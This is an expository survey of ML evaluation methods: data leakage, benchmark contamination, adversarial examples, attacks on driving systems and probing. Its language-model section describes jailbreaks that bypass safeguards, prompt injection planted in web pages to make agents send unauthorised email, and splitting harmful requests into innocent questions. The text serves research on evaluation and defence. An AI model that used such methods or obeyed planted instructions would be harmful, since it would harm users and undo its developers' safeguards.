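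Steps within one level closely resemble each other, so the number of levels is a better measure of how varied a player's experience is than the number of steps. This may help explain why these numbers are so large for such simple games, even though each CoinRun player had 256 million steps of practice. Cobbe and colleagues also found that several standard methods of discouraging memorisation improved scores on new levels. Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used these methods, presumably because they had no visible benefit when the training and test levels were the same.

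Testing on new levels from the same generator does not establish the second premise. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that a player trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator, and hand-designed levels may be quite different. Held-out tests clearly improved evaluation in this subfield, but their scores support claims only about the kind of levels the generator makes.

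### Speakers, patients and other groups

Many datasets contain several examples from each person. TIMIT, a DARPA-funded speech collection, has 6,300 recordings, ten from each of 630 speakers. If a team reserved a random fifth of them for testing, about nine speakers in ten would have recordings in both the training and test sets. A speech recogniser could then do well on the test partly because it had been trained on those voices.

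Grouping can also make a test less precise, even when no speaker appears on both sides. Suppose a test set has n cases in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 if they are identical. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average, is

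n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test set of 1,000 recordings, with 20 from each of 50 speakers and a within-speaker correlation of ρ = 0.3, gives about as much information as 149 independent recordings. Using 149 in Hoeffding's formula, as a rough guide, widens the margin from 4 percentage points to 11. Another 20 recordings from each of the same 50 speakers would raise the effective size only to about 157, while 1,000 recordings from 100 speakers would raise it to about 270.

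The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't remove the inflation in the score caused by speakers who appear in both the training and test sets. Preventing that requires putting all of a speaker's recordings in one set or the other. The overlap is a problem only if the claim is about new speakers. The maker of a dictation program that learns its owner's voice can reasonably test it on more recordings from the same owner, but a clinic that wants to diagnose new patients can't rely on results from patients in the training set.

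In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) treat overlap between training and test sets as one of eight types of leakage. They define leakage as a misleading link between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In one study, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but images from the same patients were in both the training and test sets. In another, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for it. Other researchers chose which measurements to use by looking at the whole dataset, including the test cases.

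The journal version, by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list at Princeton had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Its entries come from reviews that used different methods and looked for different errors. One review of satellite imaging found dependence between training and test data in all 17 papers it examined, while one in neuroimaging found it in 18 of 122. The list cannot show what share of all such research is wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

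Leakage can also change how models rank. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which four papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. The new ImageNet pictures left the ranking nearly intact because they were harder for every model, but a leak can help one kind of model more than another.

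Scientists in these fields adopted the held-out test without a referee to withhold the test data, and a scientist working alone usually has access to the whole dataset from the start. *Datasets* argues that other sciences could have avoided most of these errors by adopting the full benchmark format. A fixed test set with a shared procedure would make it harder to use the test data to select measurements, but it would not help if its makers had divided the patients badly between the training and test sets.

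### Language models that have already seen the test

A developer who trains a language model on much of the public web may not know whether the training data included the test questions. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data is called contamination. Hardt notes that ImageNet researchers could control what their models trained on, but people who compare language models usually can't. He compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not.

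In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had decided to stop reporting scores on this prominent coding benchmark, partly because of contamination. The benchmark contains 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. It must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests, including ones that the original fix was known to pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones.

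In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. In one case the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In others the tests also covered faults that the description left out.

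These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that has not been trained on the original fixes is unlikely to score much above 84%. A model that has memorized the fixes can exceed that limit. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the option had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The two faults therefore made each other worse, because the problems with unfair tests gave the greatest advantage to models trained on the answers.

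To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

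This is direct evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete original fix word for word.

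Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally well prepared. This would make comparisons fairer, but it would measure how good a model can become at a task rather than how good it is when a customer first uses it. He also warns that rankings from tests that combine many tasks are less stable than ImageNet's were. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones, depending on how the organisers combine the results.

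*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) proposes a bigger change for generative models, which produce text or images. It argues that evaluators should stop trying to draw training and test examples from the same source. Instead, no test example should be too similar to anything in the training data, and competitions can supply new problems. Such a test is good at separating skill from memory, but it may underestimate how useful a model will be to a programmer who mostly needs help with common faults in well-known software.

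### Standard, random and deliberately hard splits

Language researchers had already disagreed about how similar training and test data should be. Many of their datasets come with a standard split, often based on the order the texts appeared in. In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick showed that systems could rank differently on random splits of the same data, and argued for using random splits. A result that depends on one arbitrary split is poor evidence that one method is better than another.

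*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) replied that random splits are slightly worse than standard splits at predicting how well models will do on new data. Across a varied set of language tasks, random splits consistently overestimated performance. The paper recommends collecting new and more diverse data or, where that is impossible, dividing the existing data so that the training and test sets are as different as possible.

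The choice of split can change scores considerably. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022) compared ordinary splits with deliberately hard ones on the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "un-help-ful". The hard splits lowered F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by an average of 17.85 points for Zulu and 6.75 for Russian. These lower scores are realistic forecasts only if future words differ from the training data about as much as the words in the hard test sets do.

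They may also be worse for choosing between models. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) tested models for the same task on further new samples and found that random splits had ranked them more reliably. The advantage was greater when the new samples were themselves chosen to be hard. This evidence comes from a single task, and the paper does not extend its conclusion to others, but it suggests that a split can give a more cautious estimate of accuracy and still be a worse guide to which model to use.

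Dhar and colleagues conclude from their review that no split is right for every purpose. A random split works for comparing learning methods when the cases are independent, but testing a claim about new speakers requires holding out all the data from some speakers. By the same reasoning, researchers sometimes hold out an entire dataset when they test a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations.

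MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was made in the 1990s from NIST data in which Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. The researchers who made MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting them again, so each set contained digits from both. They wanted to compare learning methods, and with the original split they could not have told whether a method had failed to learn the digits or had learned them well but struggled with the students' handwriting. A bank that planned to train a digit reader on its clerks' writing and use it on customers' cheques would have learned more from the original split.

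## Adversarial examples: from images to text, language models and vehicles

A held-out test set estimates how often a model errs on cases that nobody picked to be difficult. That estimate is less useful when someone wants the model to fail, because they will look for the rare cases it gets wrong. Computer vision researchers therefore also test models on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err without changing the right answer. Researchers have since applied these tests to text, language models and cars.

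### The image version

Suppose that a classifier f correctly gives a photograph x the label y. The tester looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer, and i runs over the colour values in the picture. A common limit is ε = 8/255. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the tester may raise or lower each one by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and the tester may change all of them. The original and changed pictures can look the same to a person.

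The quantity of interest is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack, meaning a search for a harmful one, and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. It follows that

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under one attack ≤ ordinary accuracy

A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that picture. An unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor.

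Anyone who uses the score as evidence of security assumes that small changes to the input don't change the right answer, that an algorithm can find the worst case or something close to it, and that even a single wrong output matters.

These premises are reasonable for an image classifier. Shifting colours by 3% does not turn a cat into a dog. The loss usually changes smoothly with the colours, which makes an automatic search practical. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that such searches outperformed people at finding the worst cases. A classifier produces only a label, so a wrong label is a failure of the whole system. Even for image classifiers, they consider resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for security. A real attacker could ignore the limit and put a large sticker on the object.

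The limit is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In the standard image test, the attacker knows everything about the classifier (a "white-box" attack), may change colours up to the limit, and wants any wrong label. A "black-box" attacker doesn't know how the target works inside. Such an attacker may try a transfer attack, preparing the change on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the target.

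An attack's success rate means little without its threat model. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 54 attacks on self-driving systems and found that two-thirds assumed full knowledge of the target, while 9.3% assumed none. In their review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) often had to infer the threat model from a paper's description of the attack because the paper did not state it.

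Vision researchers also learned that a defence needs testing by an attacker who knows how it works. Some early defences tried to detect altered pictures from the network's activations, but newer attacks defeated them. An old attack shows only whether a defence stops that attack, much as random starts exposed the game-playing program Brute but not neural networks that had memorised their levels. An adaptive attack targets the assumptions of a particular defence. Shen and colleagues reviewed eight papers on defences for self-driving systems, and only three included an adaptive attack.

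Some defences avoid this difficulty with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. None of the defences Shen and colleagues reviewed included such a proof, and they called it an open problem to extend these proofs to the physical attacks common against self-driving systems. According to Rando and colleagues, even the basic image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

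### Text and the meaning of a small change

Text has no equivalent of a 3% change in colour. A reader can see any edit to a sentence, and one new word can reverse its meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore defined a successful attack by a goal and a list of constraints. The altered text has to fool the model, and it also has to satisfy each constraint when someone compares it with the original. They proposed four kinds, which they illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

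- semantics: the meaning stays the same, which rules out "a winter's day";
- grammaticality: the change adds no errors, such as "Shall I compares thee";
- overlap: most of the characters stay the same, which rules out heavy misspelling;
- non-suspicion: readers do not suspect a change, as they might with "Am I gonna compare thee".

The threat model determines which of these constraints apply. A student who alters a copied essay to get it past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but people who download an illegally shared document may not mind visible alterations. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that involves telling modern English from Shakespeare's.

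Morris and colleagues then examined two prominent attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which are only allowed to replace words with synonyms. The papers introducing them reported high success rates and claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning and grammar. The attacks altered film and business reviews until a classifier confused praise with criticism. One changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, but many readers would also have judged the new text negative, so the new label may not have been an error.

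In earlier studies, people often rated only how similar two texts were. They may call texts similar because few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges who saw a mixture of real sentences and ones altered by TextFooler identified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

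To find out how much of TextFooler's success depended on these violations, they kept its search method but tightened its constraints. The new version required each swapped word, and the sentence as a whole, to stay closer in meaning to the original, with thresholds chosen from human ratings. It also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further for each task.

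| Dataset | Meaning rating, original → stricter | Attack success, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, other texts) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

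The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The requirements on meaning caused nearly all of the drop. Removing the limit on word similarity while keeping the other requirements raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check instead raised it by less than two percentage points.

The looser constraints also explain why TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack. When both searched under the same constraints, GeneticAttack did slightly better, though it needed many more queries to the model. The published rates had therefore misled researchers about which search method was more successful.

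A tighter limit would also lower attack success rates on images, so the drop alone is not surprising. The experiment undermines the first premise because the original limits allowed many texts whose correct answer may have changed. The low rates under stricter limits cover only synonym swaps, so they do not prove that the classifiers were secure. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would classify full paraphrases that keep the meaning.

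Malware detection differs in that the altered program must still run and do its damage. A detector may reduce a program to a list of features, such as the system functions it calls, and in theory an attacker can edit that list until the detector labels the program harmless. The edited list is a threat only if a working malicious program matches it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) discusses the problem of finding such a program, known as inverse feature mapping. Limiting how many features may change does not ensure that the program exists, so the evaluator needs to check the program itself.

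### Language models and the missing definition of harm

Much of this research now concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue that jailbreaks and related problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than adversarial examples for images were.

Failure is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier fails if its label is wrong, but there is no formal definition of a "harmful" reply. Early studies searched replies for particular phrases, and later ones usually asked another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful, which still requires a definition. Human judges have trouble too, because someone without expert knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

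The limit on how far an attacker may change the input also loses its purpose when the test is whether a language model gives a harmful reply. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so the tester has to stay close to the original picture. If someone swaps the cat for a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the request was, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to, and researchers allow inputs of any length and style. It is then unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats a harmful passage on request provides no new information.

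Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would be pointless in the image test, because the attacker could train the classifier to give wrong answers. It makes more sense for a language model whose weights anyone can download, if the concern is that the model contains dangerous knowledge. But a defence that withstands changes to the input may fail against an attacker who can also change the model, so researchers need to report the two results separately.

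Automatic search works less well on text than on images because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, as pixel values can. Researchers also have no formula for harm, so they optimise substitutes that are easier to compute. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which human attackers still found worse failures than automatic methods. If that remains true, an automatic attack that finds nothing is weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

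Model judges add their own errors, which also matter when the judges assess agents. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. A defence can also score well because it resembles the judge. If a developer filters replies with a model much like the judge, the filter will block almost everything the judge would have called harmful, but both will miss the same dangerous replies.

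The evaluator must also check that a defended model is still useful, since one that refuses every request would be perfectly safe by this measure. For a classifier, it is enough to measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, but people use a language model for an open-ended range of tasks, so no single test set can show that it is still useful. Developers may also update a commercial model without announcing it, so two teams that test it a month apart may be testing different systems.

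Rando and colleagues find similar problems in machine unlearning. Its original aim was to produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular example. For a small classifier, researchers could test this by training that second model and comparing the two. For language models, the aim is now to remove a whole topic, such as bioweapons or the Harry Potter books, while keeping related knowledge. The topic may run through many documents, and training a second model without them is very expensive. A model may also stop producing the information while still retaining it.

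The problems are less severe in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, like a web page. The attacker often has a clear goal, such as making the agent send an email that its user did not authorise, so the test again has a definite failure that the evaluator can check for. However, there is still no natural limit on what the attacker can write, and a realistic test environment takes a lot of work to build.

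Rando and colleagues discuss four alternative views. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Researchers could impose artificial limits on language-model attacks too, such as allowing only a fixed-length addition to the request, but have mostly chosen not to.

Other researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole in a picture of guacamole but never in a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that it is still difficult to specify what the model must never produce, because an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent questions.

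A third view is that developers can make failures rare enough by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they object that secrecy prevents outsiders from running adaptive attacks, which exposed weak defences in vision.

Rando and colleagues argue that most models can still produce harmful content under attack, and that rare successes become more serious as models become more capable. They accept that newer models may be harder than older ones to attack with ordinary attempts, which many people see as progress.

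Their full title states that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The article contains no new experiments, and its case studies mainly show that progress against the worst case is hard to measure. If experts take ten times as long to break a developer's new model, the developer has learned something useful, even without a formal definition of harm, but can't conclude that the remaining failures are few or mild. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers with the second aim use narrow, well-defined problems.

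### Vehicles: from a missed sign to a missed stop

In tests on self-driving cars, failure is again clearly defined, such as a collision or a car driving past a stop sign. But in many of these cars, image recognition is only the first step. A detector looks for objects in each camera frame, a tracker combines its results over time, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. As with malware, an attack has to be physically possible, and the error it causes has to pass through all the later steps to cause such a failure.

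Researchers studying attacks on self-driving cars have often tested only the component they attacked. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021, containing 63 attacks and defences, and found that 74.6% of these were evaluated only at the component level. Camera-based object detection was the most studied target, but only 7.4% of that work included a test of the whole system. In comparable research on drones and speech systems, 100% and 94% of attack papers, respectively, included such a test. Whole-system tests are less common for cars partly because a suitable car could cost $250,000 and partly because causing crashes on purpose is dangerous. The distinction between a model's error and a harmful movement also arises in hazard tests for robots that handle objects.

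One wrong output from a detector may not matter if the system uses a tracker, which typically registers an object after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after R consecutive misses. If an attack makes the detector miss a sign with probability p in each frame, independently of other frames, the chance that it misses the sign throughout a given run of R frames is pᴿ. With p = 0.9, this is 53% for R = 6 but only 1.5% for R = 40, and researchers have tested both settings. Real misses tend to cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide.

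Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car fail to stop. They took three published attacks that alter only the surface of the sign and printed the altered signs at full size. They filmed these from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time on average, but in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

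The average success rate hid the results at the distances that mattered, since the car needed about 15 metres to brake at 30 miles per hour. One attack had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker kept it registered. The figure of 71.2% is even less informative because it averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres that detector never found the unaltered sign either. Those five ranges supply more than three-quarters of the total, so most of the apparent success was due to the detector's limited range.

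Shen and colleagues had found a similar result in simulation. They tested three stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour, the lowest speed tested. In a separate check of the third attack, detection results in the simulator and on a real road had an average correlation of 0.75, which gives the simulations some support.

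Neither result means that such attacks are harmless. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the sign patterns to account for how the car brakes and tracks objects, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Their original finding also depended on the car's settings. When they varied the tracker and the braking strength, one of the unmodified attacks caused violations in about 18% of runs. An existing attack that changes only the pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign. The finding of no violations therefore applies to particular attacks on particular systems.

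Strong evidence of a whole-system failure already existed for lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, assumed an attacker who knows the system fully and may add grey markings to a patch of road but must leave the lane lines unchanged. Here too, one wrong output was almost harmless, because steering limits kept an error in a single frame from moving the car sideways by more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour, while leaving a motorway lane required 73.5 centimetres. Sato and colleagues therefore designed the markings to keep working as the car drifted.

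They tested the markings on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people use on public roads, in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases and took 0.903 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds a typical driver needs to react. In a driving simulator, it caused a collision every time. They also fed the recorded effects of the attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even with automatic emergency braking switched on.

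Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a later version of OpenPilot in simulation, with emergency braking and a simulated driver who could intervene. They found it highly vulnerable. Steering attacks were especially difficult to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more accidents, and braking worked better when it had an independent sensor. To simulate the attacks, they changed the network's outputs by amounts that earlier studies had reported, rather than showing the camera an altered road or vehicle. The experiment therefore measures the consequences of an error, not how often an attacker could cause one.

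Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found 21 papers that demonstrated failures of a whole autonomous vehicle. These papers show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are, because the review selected papers that had demonstrated a failure, and most of the demonstrations took place in simulators and assumed full knowledge of the attacked model.

Tests on commercial cars have given mixed results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four recent car models from major brands, using substitute detectors to prepare the altered signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, 28 failed every time. The other two, both on the same car's stop-sign display, succeeded in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original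 papers' transfer tests. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour and recorded whether the sign appeared on the dashboard, so they did not measure whether any car or driver would have failed to stop.

Three of the four cars turned out to keep a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. This affects different attacks in opposite ways. Suppose there are n moments at which the car could register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

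chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the first probability is about 0.1% and the second about 99.9%, so the same detector score greatly overstates the first danger and understates the second. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for memory in their own calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks, published as about 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less.

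But memory probably does not explain most of the failures on the road. All six attacks on the one car without it failed, while both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Differences between the substitute detectors and the cars' own software are another likely cause.

Overlapping teams at the University of California, Irvine produced much of this evidence, including the review by Shen and colleagues, the road-marking attack and both studies of traffic signs. Other groups have since found errors that stop partway through a system. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), attackers falsified the data that vehicles share. Some of the resulting errors passed through detection and prediction but did not lead to an unsafe outcome, because the planner had left enough distance to the other vehicle.

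Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested such planners with altered patches in the scene. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Another changed little with the patches but did much worse when the attacker could alter the camera image directly. The tests used recorded drives, so a car that swerves still receives the images from the original route. *AD²* (2026), which compares driving systems under attack, considers recorded data insufficient and recommends closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the system observes next.

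In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* by Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), pixel changes altered the steering of real, moving vehicles. These were small research vehicles with one camera, travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second, and the attacker already had access to their software. An attacker with that much access could also change the steering commands directly, so the result is weak evidence about attacks from the roadside.

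Component scores remain common for driving systems built on models that process both images and language. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports attack success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% for three such systems, based on their responses to simulator video. It also uses BLEU, a machine translation metric, to compare each system's descriptions of a scene with and without the patch. A low score shows that the wording changed, but both descriptions can still be accurate, and neither need lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

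These systems can also read, so an attacker can influence them with text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading written signs to redirect drones and vehicles that such models control. A limit on pixel changes doesn't apply to a sign that anyone can see, so a test of this attack needs its own rule for which signs are allowed. It must also run in a closed loop to show where the vehicle goes.

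## Probes: what a network encodes and what it uses

Researchers use held-out test sets and adversarial examples to evaluate a model's outputs. To find out how the model produces them, they also study its activations, often with probes. They have trained probes on image classifiers, language models and game-playing networks, and more recently on robot policies and on chatbots that may be deceiving their users. Researchers have cited high probe scores in support of three claims that each need different evidence: that some information is present in the activations, that the network represents it in a simple form, and that the network uses it.

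### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the part of speech of each word. She runs the model on sentences that linguists have already labelled and, for every word, records the activations at one layer as a list of d numbers, h. A linear probe converts them into a probability for each of K possible labels:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

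Here W is a table of weights with K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K numbers. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on words she held out of training.

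A larger probe has one or more extra layers of its own, for example

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. It can also learn more by itself, so its score depends on the probe as well as on the network.

### From brain scans to grammar

Neuroscientists used this method first and call it decoding. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to studies such as a 2003 one in which David Cox and Robert Savoy trained classifiers on activity patterns in scans of people's visual cortex.

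Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks. They placed probes at successive depths in ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and used each one to identify the object in the picture. The error rate fell from 94% near the start of the network to 31% near the end. The later probes had an advantage because they received more numbers. Alain and Bengio averaged the activations over each picture to save memory, which left 256 numbers at the first probe and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six probes that each received 1,024 numbers, so the network probably does make objects easier to identify at later layers.

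Language researchers independently introduced probes for the layers of deep networks in the same year, and some had been using linear classifiers on word vectors since 2015. They mostly tested for grammar, such as the tense of a verb or whether a sentence's subject is singular. The method scales well enough that Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022), in *Universal and Independent*, generated 1,927 such tests in 104 languages.

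Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a high score. Serikov and colleagues compare two papers that probed for sentence length. One reported accuracies of 69.5% to 96.2% and concluded that the network somehow represented length in its lower layers. The other probed a different kind of network, reported accuracies of 38% to 51%, and called the performance solid.

### Whether the information is present

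The weakest of the three claims is often true for uninteresting reasons. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, no layer can add information about the right answer y. For successive layers h₁ and h₂,

I(y; h₂) ≤ I(y; h₁)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Anything that a sufficiently powerful probe can decode from a late layer, it could also decode from an early one, or from the input itself. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

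Alain and Bengio therefore looked at how accessible the information was. A person can spot a lion in a photograph but not in the same file printed as a string of digits, although both contain the same information. Information can also become more accessible without any learning. When they probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it, its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This makes an untrained network a useful baseline for a probe.

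Sometimes it is enough that the information is present. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of a doctor predicting clinical disorders from brain data, who may only need the prediction to be accurate. They recommend choosing a probe to suit the aim of the study. To find out whether a prediction is possible at all, researchers can use as powerful a probe as they like. To compare two descriptions of a network, they may do better with an encoder, which instead predicts the activations from the features. For example, both the sounds and the grammar of a sentence might be decodable from a layer, but if the sounds explain much more of the variation in the layer's activations, the layer is closer to a sound processor.

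### Whether the network represents it simply

Neuroscientists have often used only linear decoders, because a later brain region could plausibly extract information the same way. Ivanova and colleagues consider this reasonable but imperfect, since many computations within neurons are nonlinear, as are most steps between the layers of a language model. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the next layer could use.

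A more expressive probe has the opposite fault, because it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus became an adverb. A probe can solve this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined

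selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). The simplest probe reached only 89.0% on the real labels for that task. A larger probe may therefore sometimes be necessary, but researchers then need to limit how much it can memorise.

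Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to words being easier to identify from the first layer, which lets the probe rely more on memorised labels. When they replaced ELMo's contextual layers with an untrained network, accuracy was still 96.3%, but selectivity fell to 20.6.

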